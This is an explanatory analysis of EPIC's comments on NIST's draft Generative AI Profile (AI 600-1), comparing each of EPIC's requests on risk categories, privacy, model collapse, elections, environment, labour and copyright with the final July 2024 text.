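# EPIC's comments on NIST's draft Generative AI Profile (AI 600-1), compared with the final text

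## What was NIST drafting, and what did EPIC send?

NIST AI 600-1, the Generative AI Profile, is a US government guide to managing the risks of generative AI, which produces text, images, audio and video. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that writes technical standards and guidance, released a draft in April 2024, took public comments until 2 June, and published the final text on 26 July. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a public interest group in Washington that works on privacy through research, advocacy and litigation, submitted comments. EPIC agreed with the draft's focus on harms that already happen. It wanted NIST to tie the list of risks more closely to the agency's earlier work, widen several entries and add a new one.

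Companies don't have to follow the profile, but EPIC still took its wording seriously. Early in its *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2024), dated 2 June, EPIC said that specific guidelines would help enforcement agencies, judges and legislators see where the leading companies fall short. It feared that vague guidelines could give careless or malicious developers language for resisting regulation later.

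### The framework behind the profile

The profile builds on NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), which Congress called for in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. The framework is voluntary and is meant for organisations of any size and sector that design, develop, deploy or use AI systems. It defines risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how bad its consequences would be. NIST leaves the acceptable level of risk to each organisation and the laws and norms that bind it.

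The AI RMF is built around four functions. Govern covers the organisation as a whole, including who is responsible for what, which policies apply and how seriously people take risk. Map covers a particular system and its setting. Staff work out what the system is for, who will use it and whom it might hurt, and should then know enough to decide whether to build or deploy it. Under Measure, the organisation assesses the system with tests and metrics, and under Manage, it acts on the results and keeps watching for new problems. NIST divides each function into categories and subcategories, and each subcategory describes an outcome. The outcome for Govern 1.1, for example, is that an organisation understands, manages and documents the legal requirements that apply to its AI. Users may pick the parts that suit their resources, as NIST did not intend the framework to be a checklist.

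The framework also includes a diagram that groups harms by whether they affect people, organisations or ecosystems. It lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI: validity and reliability; safety; security and resilience; accountability and transparency; explainability and interpretability; protection of privacy; and fairness, which includes managing harmful bias.

A NIST profile applies the functions and subcategories to a specific setting, application or technology. A profile could cover hiring or housing, for example. Nearly every industry uses generative AI, so NIST made this profile "cross-sectoral", meaning that a bank and a hospital should both be able to use it.

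### From executive order to final text

Section 4.1(a)(i)(A) of President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023 directed the Secretary of Commerce to have NIST develop a companion to the AI RMF for generative AI. NIST cites that section in the final profile, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024). President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

NIST started with a request for information in December 2023, and EPIC replied on 2 February 2024. That reply, *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2024), shares its title and much of its argument with EPIC's June submission. EPIC mainly argued that generative AI needs no entirely new framework. A chatbot and an older automated system may err in different ways, but poor data and poor testing cause problems in both, so impact assessments, accuracy tests and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make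 a system misbehave) should help with both. NIST had warned in the AI RMF that people may assume AI systems work well in all settings. EPIC extended the warning to synthetic content, which can seem more accurate than it is.

In February, EPIC singled out some risks for extra safeguards, including hallucination and model collapse. Its example of hallucination was ChatGPT naming a law professor as a sexual harasser, although nobody had made such an allegation. Model collapse is the loss of variety and accuracy that occurs when developers train models repeatedly on the output of other models. The February comments also covered data minimization, which means collecting and keeping only the personal data needed for a stated purpose.

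On 29 April NIST released four drafts: the profile, guidance on secure software development (SP 800-218A), an overview of techniques for labelling and detecting synthetic content (AI 100-4) and a plan for international work on AI standards (AI 100-5). In the Federal Register of 7 May, NIST (2024) stated that replies to the December request had informed the profile. EPIC therefore had a chance to influence the text before a draft existed, which makes it harder to tell what the June comments achieved.

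Laurie Locascio, NIST's director at the time, described the risks of generative AI as "significantly different from those we see with traditional software" in the U.S. Department of Commerce's press release for the drafts, *Department of Commerce Announces New Actions to Implement President Biden’s Executive Order*. EPIC had urged NIST to treat the same risks as extensions of familiar ones. The two positions are compatible, since Locascio was comparing generative AI with software in general and EPIC was comparing it with older AI. But they differ in emphasis, and EPIC returned to that difference in June.

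Comments closed on 2 June. NIST lists about eighty submitters for the profile, including Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, the National Fair Housing Alliance and a group of state attorneys general. EPIC's entry is dated 2 June. Less than eight weeks later, NIST published the final profile, along with the final software guidance and standards plan. The final overview of synthetic content came later.

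### Twelve risks and a long list of actions

Section 2 of the draft listed twelve categories of risk that NIST considered unique to generative AI or made worse by it. The table below follows the definitions in Holistic AI's *NIST AI RMF Generative AI Use Case Profiles* (2024), a summary by a company that sells AI governance software. The table's last column marks the categories that EPIC proposed to change.

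| Risk category in the draft | What it covered | Change proposed by EPIC |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN Information | Easier access to information on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | No |
| Confabulation | False content that a model states with confidence, often called hallucination | Yes |
| Dangerous or Violent Recommendations | Content that incites, radicalises or threatens; advice on self-harm or crime | Yes |
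| Data Privacy | Leaks of personal or sensitive data, and the re-identification of people in anonymous data | Yes |
| Environmental | Damage to ecosystems from the resources that training consumes | Yes |
| Human-AI Configuration | Bad arrangements between people and systems, such as over-reliance, emotional entanglement or misuse | Yes |
| Information Integrity | Easier production of unvetted or misleading content, up to large disinformation campaigns | Yes |
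| Information Security | Easier hacking, and new openings for attacks on AI systems themselves | No |
| Intellectual Property | Unauthorised use of copyrighted or licensed material, exposure of trade secrets, plagiarism | Yes |
| Obscene, Degrading, and/or Abusive Content | Synthetic child sexual abuse material, and intimate images of adults without their consent | Yes |
| Toxicity, Bias, and Homogenization | Hate speech and stereotypes, worse performance for some groups and languages, overly uniform output | No |
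| Value Chain and Component Integration | Third-party data and components of unclear origin or quality | No |

The list contains 12 risks, though published counts differ. The U.S. Department of Commerce spoke of 13, while Miller (2024), in *NIST Unveils Draft Guidance Reports Following Biden's AI Executive Order*, gave ten, apparently because two pairs of names had run together. EPIC used the count of 12 in June, as did the law firm Hogan Lovells in its briefing, *US National Institute of Standards and Technology issues draft guidance*.

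After the risks, the draft set out tables of actions, more than 400 by the Commerce Department's count. NIST labelled some parts of the tables "foundational", which Miller explains as the minimum an organisation should do about generative AI. The final tables don't use this label and are much shorter. NIST put the number of actions at "just over 200" in its 26 July announcement, *Department of Commerce Announces New Guidance, Tools*.

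The first suggested action in the final tables is GV-1.1-001. GV stands for Govern, 1.1 for the subcategory on legal requirements, and 001 for the first action under it. (The prefixes for the other functions are MP, MS and MG.) The action is to "align GAI development and use with applicable laws and regulations", where GAI means generative AI, and NIST specifically names data privacy and copyright law. The action has three tags for the risk categories it addresses: Data Privacy, Intellectual Property, and Harmful Bias and Homogenization, the last of which replaced the draft's category on toxicity and bias. A privacy officer can use the tags to find every action marked Data Privacy. The tagging is not entirely consistent, since GV-1.4-002, on acceptable use policies, has the tag "Civil Rights violations", which is not one of the twelve categories.

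Govern 1.1 is also an example of how NIST cut the text. Holistic AI reproduced two actions from that part of the draft, a wordier version of the compliance action and one that told organisations to disclose their use of generative AI to end users. Only the compliance action remains under Govern 1.1 in the final profile. Tech Policy Press' *Without Accounting for Bias and Discrimination, AI Safety Standards Will Fall Short* accepts that such a long draft needed trimming, but objects that the actions on bias became less specific, including those on participatory methods and testing for discrimination.

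A public working group of more than 2,500 members contributed to the profile, focusing on four subjects: governance, content provenance (the record of where a piece of content came from), testing before deployment, and the disclosure of incidents. NIST explains that the suggested actions primarily address these four, so a risk outside them can have a full description in Section 2 but comparatively few actions. A group like EPIC could therefore persuade NIST to widen the definition of a risk without getting any suggested actions to address it.

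### EPIC and its submission

EPIC was founded in 1994 and had been in disputes with the government over automated decisions well before ChatGPT. It had sued the Justice Department for documents on "evidence-based risk assessment tools" and the Department of Homeland Security for records of a programme that purported to assess the probability that someone would commit a crime. It had also commented on the second draft of the AI RMF in September 2022. At various times EPIC had pressed for stronger accountability mechanisms in the framework, and for prohibitions on uses such as emotion recognition. NIST's voluntary framework contains no such bans, but EPIC told the agency in February 2024 that the framework had shaped its advocacy, and it wanted developers to adopt all of it.

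EPIC attached two of its own research reports to its June submission. *Generating Harms* (May 2023) covers information manipulation, harassment and extortion, data collection, security, intellectual property, climate, labour and discrimination. Its sections explain a problem, the harms that follow from it, and what scholars and regulators have tried. EPIC described these as "documented and anticipated harms", so some were forecasts when it wrote the report. *Generating Harms II* (2024) covers elections, the demand for training data, the effects of synthetic content on later models, and the licensing of creators' work to AI companies.

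EPIC borrowed its vocabulary from two existing typologies of harm. The law professors Danielle Citron and Daniel Solove divide privacy harms into physical, economic, reputational, psychological, autonomy, discrimination and relationship harms. Joy Buolamwini of the Algorithmic Justice League, a group that campaigns against biased AI, divides algorithmic harms into loss of opportunity, economic loss and social stigmatization. Both typologies classify harms by how they affect people. NIST's twelve categories are more mixed, covering kinds of output, kinds of misuse and parts of the supply chain.

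EPIC's own text takes up only the first 15 pages of the submission. It has one part for each of the four drafts except the software guidance.

EPIC's comments on AI 100-4 and AI 100-5 are short. AI 100-4, the overview of synthetic content, covers watermarks, which are signals that a developer hides in an image's pixels or metadata to show that AI made it. EPIC had supported watermarks in February as an imperfect aid to transparency. In June it pointed to University of Maryland research that had found ways to remove them and to insert false ones, and it asked NIST to add a column to its table of techniques listing the common limitations of each. On AI 100-5, the standards plan, EPIC asked for more frequent and explicit ways for civil society, academics and affected communities to take part. As an example of what they could offer, it cited Data Privacy Brazil, a nonprofit that had already studied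 how AI rules in different countries might fit together. EPIC also wanted the plan to include researcher access to AI datasets and models.

The longest part concerns the profile, where EPIC limited its substantive feedback to Section 2, the list of risks, and did not go through the 400 actions. Under Data Privacy, though, it did request new actions endorsing data minimization and purpose limitation (using data only for the purpose for which an organisation collected it). In all, EPIC made one request about structure, proposed seven changes to existing categories, and asked for one new category on data degradation, its term for low-quality synthetic content crowding out reliable content, both for readers and as training data.

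In its news item of 4 June, EPIC (2024) described this as specific feedback on the twelve risks. The seven proposed changes affect eight of the risks, because one change would merge confabulation with information integrity. EPIC proposed nothing for the category on toxicity and bias, although *Generating Harms* has a section on discrimination. EPIC opened the submission with its request about structure, asking NIST to sort the risks by whom they harm and how, and to explain how the new list fits the classifications already in the AI RMF.

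## Did NIST reorganise its list of risks as EPIC asked?

NIST mostly did not reorganise its list of risks as EPIC asked. The final profile still has twelve categories in alphabetical order, and the one on bias moved from eleventh place to sixth only because its new name begins with H. NIST did not sort the risks by whom they harm, merge confabulation with information integrity, or add data degradation. It did connect the list to the AI RMF, which was EPIC's main structural concern, and it discussed model collapse within the category on bias.

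### Sorting the risks by whom and how they harm

EPIC counted three overlapping ways of classifying risks and responses in the AI RMF: by the target of the harm, by the seven traits of a trustworthy system, and by the four functions. The draft's list of twelve risks added a fourth, and EPIC could not see how it fitted with the other three. It worried that companies would treat the profile as a parallel framework and overlook safeguards in the AI RMF that also apply to generative AI. For example, a bank that already tests its credit models for fairness under the AI RMF and then buys a chatbot needs to know whether the profile adds to those tests or replaces them.

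EPIC said NIST should at least sort the risks by harm and "above all" should connect the new list to the older classifications. It offered two typologies from its own reports as models for the sorting. Citron and Solove's typology has seven privacy harms, including a broad autonomy group that covers coercion, manipulation, failure to inform, thwarted expectations, lack of control and chilling effects (people holding back out of fear). Buolamwini's typology has three groups, which are closer to the decisions institutions make. Loss of opportunity covers jobs, insurance, social benefits, housing and education, while economic loss covers credit and unequal prices. Social stigmatization includes surveillance, loss of liberty and the reinforcement of stereotypes.

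The table applies both typologies to an invented case in which a clinic's chatbot tells a stranger that a named patient has bipolar disorder, and the news spreads.

| Typology | Kind of harm | What could happen to the patient |
|---|---|---|
| Citron and Solove | Physical | An abusive former partner learns which clinic the patient attends and waits outside |
| Citron and Solove | Economic | The patient pays for a lawyer |
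| Citron and Solove | Reputational | Colleagues begin to doubt the patient's work |
| Citron and Solove | Psychological | The patient worries about who else knows |
| Citron and Solove | Autonomy | The patient, who never knew the chatbot had access to the record, tells doctors less in future |
| Citron and Solove | Discrimination | A manager refuses a promotion because of the diagnosis |
| Citron and Solove | Relationship | The patient stops trusting the clinic |
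| Buolamwini | Loss of opportunity | An insurer's software rejects the patient's application |
| Buolamwini | Economic loss | A lender's software sets a higher interest rate |
| Buolamwini | Social stigmatization | An employer starts monitoring the patient more closely |

An engineer who knows only that the chatbot leaks data might stop at fixing the leak. The table gives the clinic reasons to warn the patient quickly and ask about safety at home. It also shows why neither typology could easily have organised NIST's list, since a single leak belongs in every row. Neither typology has an obvious place for polluted water or help with a chemical weapon. EPIC recognised part of this problem, because it also suggested frameworks for harms to organisations, the environment and the public. The typologies would have worked better as a second set of labels beside the twelve categories.

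NIST did add a second set of labels, but in the final profile these are the traits of trustworthy AI relevant to each risk, listed at the end of each of the twelve entries. Data Privacy, the category for the clinic's leak, has four: accountable and transparent, privacy enhanced, safe, and secure and resilient. Those labels could help the clinic find controls it already has. They give little information about harm to the patient, though the entry's text does mention extortion, dignitary harm and adverse decisions. Some labels are also too broad to help anyone set priorities. "Safe", for example, appears on ten of the twelve risks.

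SIIA (2024), a trade association for nearly 400 software and information companies, also asked NIST to place the risks within the AI RMF's traits in its submission of 2 June. It found that eleven of the twelve risks fitted and proposed handling the environment separately. In the final profile, NIST mapped all twelve. This mapping is probably new, since SIIA is unlikely to have asked for something already in the draft.

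Patrick Hall, who was close to the drafting and whom NIST thanks in the final profile, published a similar mapping with Daniel Atherton, using the draft's category names. The table in their *Generative AI Risk Management Resources* (2024) lists the same traits as NIST for six of the twelve risks and differs by one trait for each of the other six. They presented it as an example and noted that many mappings are possible.

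In footnote 5, NIST also suggested that organisations could group the risks into technical risks (or malfunctions), misuse by people, and risks to society or whole ecosystems. NIST took this grouping partly from the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, which SIIA dates to May 2024, so the footnote in its present form must be newer than the April draft. *Comments on NIST's Draft Profile on Generative AI*, by Anderljung and colleagues at the research organisation GovAI, also urged NIST to categorise the risks, as EPIC did.

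NIST groups the risks in footnote 5 mainly by cause, whereas EPIC had asked for a grouping by victim and effect. NIST's grouping is also rather loose. It puts Data Privacy in all three groups and counts Human-AI Configuration as misuse, although NIST defines that risk largely as people trusting a system too much, avoiding it without good reason or becoming attached to it. The grouping is optional, so a company can ignore it and still follow the rest of the profile.

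NIST responds more directly to EPIC's worry about a parallel framework in Section 3 of the final profile, where it tells organisations that the activities in the AI RMF and its Playbook, a companion guide of suggested steps, already apply to generative AI. The bank should therefore keep its fairness tests and also consider the profile's actions. NIST met a good part of the request that EPIC put "above all" through that statement and the mapping to traits. It did not meet the request that EPIC called the minimum, because its list does not sort the risks by the people, organisations or ecosystems they harm.

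### One category for false content, or two?

EPIC wanted to merge confabulation and information integrity under the name "Information Manipulation". It argued that the underlying risk in both is that people believe something false or synthetic. It accepted that the causes differ, tracing confabulations to shortcomings in development and information integrity problems to careless or deliberate acts by users. But false content from either source can damage trust, crowd out accurate material and influence what people do.

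EPIC quoted the Princeton professor Arvind Narayanan, who said generative AI is very good at being persuasive but is not trained to produce true statements. EPIC concluded from this that a model built to sound plausible, whether or not it is right, does much the same harm as a person who argues that way. It added that a single category would simplify compliance and could still cover both the model's errors and the user's misuse.

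The argument depends on the effects being equal, and EPIC was not consistent about that. It wrote that the impact is "often the same" and, in the next paragraph, that the impacts are the same. Only the weaker claim is believable. NIST gives the example of a doctor who reads a confabulated summary of a patient's records and makes the wrong diagnosis. That error may affect nobody outside the hospital, and it has no effect on public debate. NIST's example for information integrity is a fake image of an explosion at the Pentagon that briefly moved the stock market. In both cases someone believes something untrue, but the victims and the scale are different. "Manipulation" is also an odd word for the doctor's case, where nobody meant to deceive anyone.

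The remedies differ even more. Because the hospital wants true summaries, it can test the model against real records, have staff check its output and keep it away from tasks where it often fails. Making the model more accurate won't stop a propagandist who wants convincing falsehoods, and it may even help, since effective propaganda often includes correct details. To deal with propagandists, a developer has to rely on other measures, such as acceptable-use rules, account monitoring and records of where content came from. Those records would help the doctor little, since the doctor already knows that a machine wrote the summary.

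NIST's suggested actions follow this division. From Govern 1.1 to Govern 5.1, three actions are tagged Confabulation. They concern minimum performance thresholds before deployment, better documentation of how systems work, and information for users before they start. Nine are tagged Information Integrity, and several of those are about tracing content or checking that tracing methods work. No action in that range has both tags. A merged category could have contained all twelve, as EPIC said, but a hospital worried about wrong summaries would then have had to search all twelve for the three it needed.

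NIST kept confabulation and information integrity as separate categories, and in footnote 5 it lists the first under malfunction and the second under misuse. It still connects them. In the information integrity entry, NIST explains that generative AI can spread misinformation unintentionally, "particularly if the content stems from confabulations". The two entries also share three of their four traits: safe, valid and reliable, and explainable and interpretable. This seems better than merging the categories, because a confabulation that stays in a patient's file need not count as an information integrity problem, though one that reaches the public can.

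### Data degradation and model collapse

EPIC asked NIST to list "data degradation or model collapse" as a separate risk, covering harm to both readers and developers. It said that readers now have to search through material such as incoherent articles written to attract clicks. It also thought that synthetic training data would make it harder for new companies to build models by the usual methods.

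NIST did not reorganise its list as EPIC asked, but it warns in Section 2.6, on harmful bias and homogenization, that model collapse could make a model less robust and its output more uniform. NIST also suggests, in action GV-1.3-005, keeping an updated hierarchy of risks, which might include special risk levels for model collapse and for algorithmic monoculture, in which many organisations depend on the same model and so fail together. This is a modest step, because a company could rank model collapse carefully without removing any synthetic text from its training data.

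The wording of that action seems to predate EPIC's June comments. Le annotated a draft table of actions for generative AI in reply to NIST's earlier request for information. One line in that table proposes "specialized risk levels" for "model collapse and algorithmic monoculture", and another proposes an updated hierarchy of risks. NIST's final action reads like a combination of the two. The table also links model collapse to the spread of overly homogenised content, as NIST does in Section 2.6.

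It is less clear whether the passage in Section 2.6 was already in the April draft. One question Hall and Atherton wrote for the draft's category on toxicity, bias and homogenization is how likely a system's outputs are to become training inputs later. At least one contributor therefore knew of the connection between homogenised output and future training, but that doesn't show when the passage was written.

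To support its request, EPIC quoted a 2023 paper by Ilia Shumailov and colleagues, *The Curse of Recursion*, as saying that model collapse "is inevitable, even for cases with almost ideal conditions". NIST links to the same paper but says only that collapse "can occur" when developers over-rely on synthetic data.

A small example shows how collapse happens. Suppose one sentence in a thousand in the original data is in a rare dialect, and a model reproduces that proportion perfectly. A developer takes 1,000 sentences from the model to train the next one. The chance that none of them is in the dialect is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%. If that happens and the developer has thrown the original data away, the next model has no way to learn the dialect, and neither do its successors. Common material survives much longer than rare material, so small groups and languages are likely to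 disappear from the data first, which is a good reason to discuss collapse alongside bias.

The example works only because the developer throws the original data away. In April 2024, two months before EPIC sent its comments, Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues compared that practice with keeping all the earlier data and adding synthetic data to it. They could calculate the result exactly for a simple form of linear regression. If the first model's error is E and each generation trains only on the output of the one before, the error after n generations is n × E, so the tenth model has ten times the first's error. If the data accumulate, the error is E × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²), which is about 1.55E after ten generations and never exceeds 1.65E. In their experiments with language models and with models for images and molecules, performance also got worse when they replaced the data and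 held up when they accumulated it.

Even Shumailov and colleagues found only minor degradation in a language model when they kept a random tenth of the original data in each round. So "inevitable" is true of a particular procedure, not of synthetic data in general. In *Comments on Shumailov et al*, Schaeffer argues that researchers induce collapse in ways that don't match how companies train models. He points out that the training data for Meta's Llama models grew from 1.4 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) to 2 trillion and then 15 trillion. Schaeffer co-wrote the April 2024 paper, so his judgement isn't independent, but the growth in the datasets is a fair objection to experiments that keep replacing a dataset of fixed size.

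Accumulation does not make synthetic data harmless, however. In a paper for a 2025 machine learning conference, Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues studied regression models trained on a mixture of real and synthetic data. They found that even 1% synthetic data can stop larger training sets from improving the model. This is compatible with the earlier result, because Gerstgrasser and colleagues asked whether errors keep growing from one generation to the next, not whether more data keeps reducing them. A model could therefore avoid the runaway failure that EPIC described and still learn less from each new batch of web text.

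This evidence supports NIST's cautious wording more than the line EPIC quoted, and model collapse doesn't clearly need its own category. EPIC's point about new companies still has some force. Accumulation helps developers who hold plenty of text from before synthetic content became common. A newcomer can use public archives of the older web, but it has to separate human writing from machine output in anything recent. Section 2.6 does not mention this effect on competition.

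NIST took up less of EPIC's concern about how data degradation affects readers. Its entry on information integrity covers false and misleading content and the resulting loss of trust. But a page of search results full of dull, repetitive and roughly accurate articles can also hide the one article worth reading, even if nobody meant to mislead. EPIC may have made this harm easier to leave out by presenting little evidence. It asserted that synthetic content had "demonstrably worsened" life online for the average user but cited only its own research, and NIST had limited the profile to risks with an existing empirical basis.

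## Did NIST add the privacy protections and other harms that EPIC named?

NIST did not add data minimization or purpose limitation, the limits EPIC wanted, to its suggested actions, although Section 2.4 describes training on personal data as a risk. The action tables include parts of EPIC's requests on extortion and local environmental harm, but NIST added very little about workers and creators. The final text covers bias in much more detail than any of these topics, although EPIC had not asked NIST to change that category.

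### Data minimization and purpose limitation

EPIC supported most of the draft's treatment of privacy, including its coverage of leaks and web scraping. It complained that developers have an incentive to collect whatever data they can find, because models tend to improve with more of it. EPIC quoted an earlier NIST report on attacks against machine learning, which noted that developers commonly scrape "a wide range of uncurated sources". EPIC said this practice causes two harms. Bad inputs lead to wrong outputs, and models can later reveal accurate but sensitive information, either in an unrelated conversation or when somebody attacks them. EPIC therefore asked for actions that "explicitly endorse" both principles for data used to train, test and run models.

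Suppose a shop wants to train a customer service chatbot on five years of chat logs. Under data minimization, it would remove names, addresses and card numbers, along with any chats that aren't useful for training. Under purpose limitation, it would also need the customers' permission to use their messages for training, because they wrote to the shop to get refunds.

In Section 2.4, NIST warns that training on personal data puts "widely accepted privacy principles" at risk, including transparency, individual participation (including consent) and purpose specification. Purpose specification means stating what the data are for, while purpose limitation also requires the organisation to keep to what it stated. NIST links the passage to Circular A-130, a White House policy on how federal agencies manage information. The circular's list of privacy principles includes minimization, but the word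 does not appear in the final profile.

"Purpose" appears more often, nearly always referring to what a system is for. MP-1.1-001, which has the Data Privacy tag, lists factors to consider when identifying intended purposes, including internal or external use and how broadly the system will apply. The shop could follow it by writing down "public chatbot for customer service", without asking what its customers had agreed to.

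Twenty-nine actions have the Data Privacy tag. Only two have no other tag, and both concern finding personal data in a model's output. Many of the rest cover legal compliance, checks on suppliers, or documentation. The table lists the actions that come closest to a limit on data, including one without the tag.

| Action | What NIST suggests | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| MP-4.1-005 | Set policies for collecting and keeping data and for its minimum quality, with leaks of personal information in mind | How much to collect, since a policy of keeping everything would count |
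| MP-4.1-010 | Check whether the use of sensitive training data is consistent with the law | Uses that are legal but unnecessary |
| MS-2.2-002 | Consider removing personal information when tracking where content came from | Personal information in the training data |
| MS-2.2-003 | Let human subjects withdraw, or revoke consent to the use of their data | People whose data a developer scraped without ever dealing with them |
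| MG-2.2-009 | Consider synthetic data that does not disclose personal information | Whether the developer still collects the real data |
| GV-6.2-007 | Avoid contract terms that contribute to unauthorised data collection by vendors, such as secondary use | What the organisation does with its own data |

GV-6.2-007 comes closest to purpose limitation because it mentions secondary use, which means use for a new purpose. But it lacks the Data Privacy tag, so a privacy officer who relied on the tags would miss it. They would also miss MS-2.10-001, which suggests red-teaming a model to see whether it reveals personal information or training data, even though that action is in the subcategory on privacy risk.

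In MG-3.1-004, NIST recommends reasonable measures to review training data for intellectual property and for information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and to remove it where appropriate. For personal data, NIST suggests only assessing whether the training data contain privacy violations (MS-2.6-002). It could easily have added a suggestion to remove unnecessary personal data.

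There are some reasons to hesitate over requiring purpose limitation and minimization, though NIST does not give any. Purpose limitation is hard to apply to a general-purpose model. If "training a general-purpose model" counts as a purpose, the limit excludes almost nothing, and if it doesn't, the limit rules out most web scraping. Minimization can also make it harder to test for bias. NIST suggests in MS-2.11-004 checking how well the data cover demographic groups, which an organisation can't easily do if it has deleted everything about who is in the data. EPIC discussed neither problem. It also failed to distinguish the quantity of data from its quality. A small dataset can be full of mistakes, and NIST deals with accuracy and relevance separately in MP-2.3-002.

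EPIC's argument about leaks is stronger, and NIST provides some of the evidence for it. NIST notes in Section 2.4 that memorization can pose greater privacy risks even for data found in only a few training samples. An output filter may miss a phone number, but a model can't memorize a number that was never in its training data. Data minimization would still leave some risk, because models can also infer sensitive facts about people by combining scattered information.

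The final definition of the privacy risk is closer to EPIC's position than the draft was. The draft, as Holistic AI reproduced it, covered the leakage, unauthorised disclosure or de-anonymization of sensitive data. The final definition adds unauthorised "use". It could therefore cover a shop's unauthorised use of what its customers wrote, even if its chatbot never repeats any of it.

NIST's suggested actions on data protection may be weaker in the final profile than in the draft. The law firm Hunton's summary of the draft, *NIST Generative AI Profile Highlights Actions for Addressing Data Protection Risks*, lists curating accurate and relevant datasets and considering synthetic data "in place of real-world data". In the final profile, NIST suggests reviewing and documenting relevance, and it no longer describes synthetic data as a replacement. Hunton was paraphrasing and gave only examples,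 so the real change may be smaller than it looks. The examples did not include data minimization.

### Elections, scams and extortion

EPIC wanted the category on dangerous or violent recommendations to mention election manipulation and political violence. It cited a case in Slovakia, where fake recordings of a party leader discussing how to rig an election spread on social media just before the vote, which the party lost. It also cited a test by Radio-Canada journalists, who had got GPT-4o, then OpenAI's latest model, to produce content promoting fascism in Quebec and political violence against minorities only days before EPIC filed its comments.

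NIST renamed the category to "Dangerous, Violent, or Hateful Content", but the final profile does not mention elections there or anywhere else. The closest item is GV-1.3-006, on reconsidering an organisation's risk tolerance, which lists "impacts on democratic processes" among the broad risks and is tagged with this category. MP-1.1-002 also suggests assessing effects on democratic institutions, but it is tagged only for bias.

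EPIC mostly failed here, but its Slovak example was a poor fit for the category. The recordings did not tell anyone to hurt people, and NIST covers deliberate disinformation under information integrity. The Radio-Canada example does fit, and NIST's general wording on inciting and radicalising content already covers it. EPIC also gave no figures for its claim that dangerous content frequently stems from political violence and election manipulation. Its better argument was that a company that sees elections named in the guidance might bring in extra moderators before a vote. The phrase "democratic processes" in a long list is less likely to prompt that.

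EPIC asked NIST to look beyond obviously obscene or degrading images when addressing abusive content. A synthetic voice message imitating a relative may contain nothing offensive and still help someone force the listener into an exploitative situation. EPIC called scams, blackmail and extortion some of the oldest and most common abuses of generative AI, and said the draft was "almost entirely silent" on them.

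Section 2.11 of the final profile is still about sexual imagery. It describes possible effects on victims, including worse mental health, substance abuse and suicidal thoughts, which partly meets EPIC's separate request for more on downstream effects. Elsewhere, Section 2.4 mentions extortion as a harm that can follow when personal information is exposed, and Section 2.8 covers fraudulent content that impersonates people. Action MS-2.6-006 also calls for verifying that systems properly handle queries that could facilitate extortion or targeted impersonation.

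MS-2.6-006 is a partial success for EPIC, but it is hard to find because it is tagged for weapons information and information security, not for abusive content. It also works only if the query shows signs of misuse. If someone asks for a voice message that says "I've lost my phone, please ring me on this number", a filter has little basis for flagging it. EPIC had this kind of case in mind, and it calls for other checks, such as whether the person whose voice is being copied has agreed to it.

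### Communities near data centres

The draft's environmental category dealt mainly with how many resources generative AI uses. EPIC asked NIST to also consider where it uses them. If developers cut their global carbon footprint but concentrate their servers in one region, the people there could still suffer badly. EPIC also said that a few large companies control most of the resources, which makes it harder for smaller ones to enter the market with less wasteful methods.

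Section 2.5 covers energy and carbon. NIST cites an estimate that the carbon emissions from training one large language model can equal those of flying from New York to San Francisco and back 300 times. It also says that generating text takes more energy than classifying it, and that there is no agreed method for estimating the overall impact. The section doesn't mention smaller competitors or people who live near data centres.

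The tables go further, with MS-2.12-003 suggesting that companies measure or estimate the energy and water a model consumes. MS-2.11-003, which is tagged Environmental, suggests identifying the groups and ecosystems that a system might affect "through direct engagement with potentially impacted communities". A company that followed both suggestions would talk to the people living near its servers and could tell them how much water its model uses.

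But NIST does not suggest breaking the figures down by place. A company with two data centres that each use a million litres of water a day, one beside a large lake and the other in a town with a drought, could report two million litres without mentioning the town. Carbon offsets, which NIST covers in MS-2.12-004, don't solve this problem, because planting trees in another country doesn't replace the town's water. The final text provides a way to notice local harm, but not the explicit description of it that EPIC had requested.

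The final profile also improves the definition by referring to the resources used in training "or operating" models, where Holistic AI's version of the draft refers to training. A data centre that serves a popular model keeps using power and water after training ends, for as long as people use the model.

### Workers and creators

EPIC asked NIST to add labour risks to Human-AI Configuration, the category on how people and systems work together. It pointed out that a small design decision can have large effects on someone's job. An image generator can produce editable elements for an illustrator to work with, or a finished picture that may leave a client with no need for the illustrator. EPIC also listed the devaluation of labour, growing inequality and harmful licensing practices, and cited news outlets that had cut staff and used articles written by ChatGPT instead.

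NIST did not add any of this to Section 2.7, its entry for that category. The opening of Section 2 does give labour markets and "the creative economies" as examples of where ecosystem-wide effects may appear. NIST adds in a footnote that many studies have projected AI's effect on work but fewer have looked at generative AI. Since the profile covers only risks with existing evidence, this gap in research may explain why NIST went no further.

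The actions that mention labour mostly concern people who help to build or maintain the systems. NIST lists "labor practices" among the supply chain risks to test in MG-3.1-002, and in MS-2.6-001 it suggests assessing the health of people who see violent or sexual material during training and maintenance. These harms are real but differ from the ones EPIC described. An illustrator might have some say under MP-3.4-006, which suggests involving end users and practitioners in prototyping and testing. But the illustrator whom the client no longer hires is not an end user, and no action clearly covers that person, so this request failed almost completely.

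EPIC's intellectual property request was no more successful. EPIC wanted NIST to consider the effects of legal violations, not only the violations themselves. These effects include lost income, a lower value for work made without AI, and distress among people whose work was used as training data. EPIC also worried about licensing deals in which a platform relies on its terms of use to sell its users' work to an AI company and pays the creators nothing.

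Section 2.10 of the final profile is about whether training on copyrighted works is fair use and whether a model's output infringes copyright. It also mentions the use of a person's likeness or voice without permission, but does not discuss income, distress or the terms that platforms impose. Several actions deal with contracts and usage rights, but they help the organisations that sign them. If a website legally sells a photographer's pictures, she is not a party to the deal, and an organisation reading Section 2.10 would have little reason to see a risk.

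EPIC asked NIST to expand the category's treatment of economic harm to creators, but the final definition is narrower than the draft's. In the wording that Holistic AI published, the draft covered plagiarism or replication "with related economic or ethical impacts". The final version has "plagiarism or illegal replication", so NIST removed the definition's only mention of economic impacts.

### Bias and civil rights

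EPIC raised discrimination mainly through its harm typologies and reports, and in a remark that many developers play down current harms to marginalised communities. The final text's treatment of bias therefore does not answer a specific request from EPIC, but it shows how much NIST was willing to do about a harm to people's rights.

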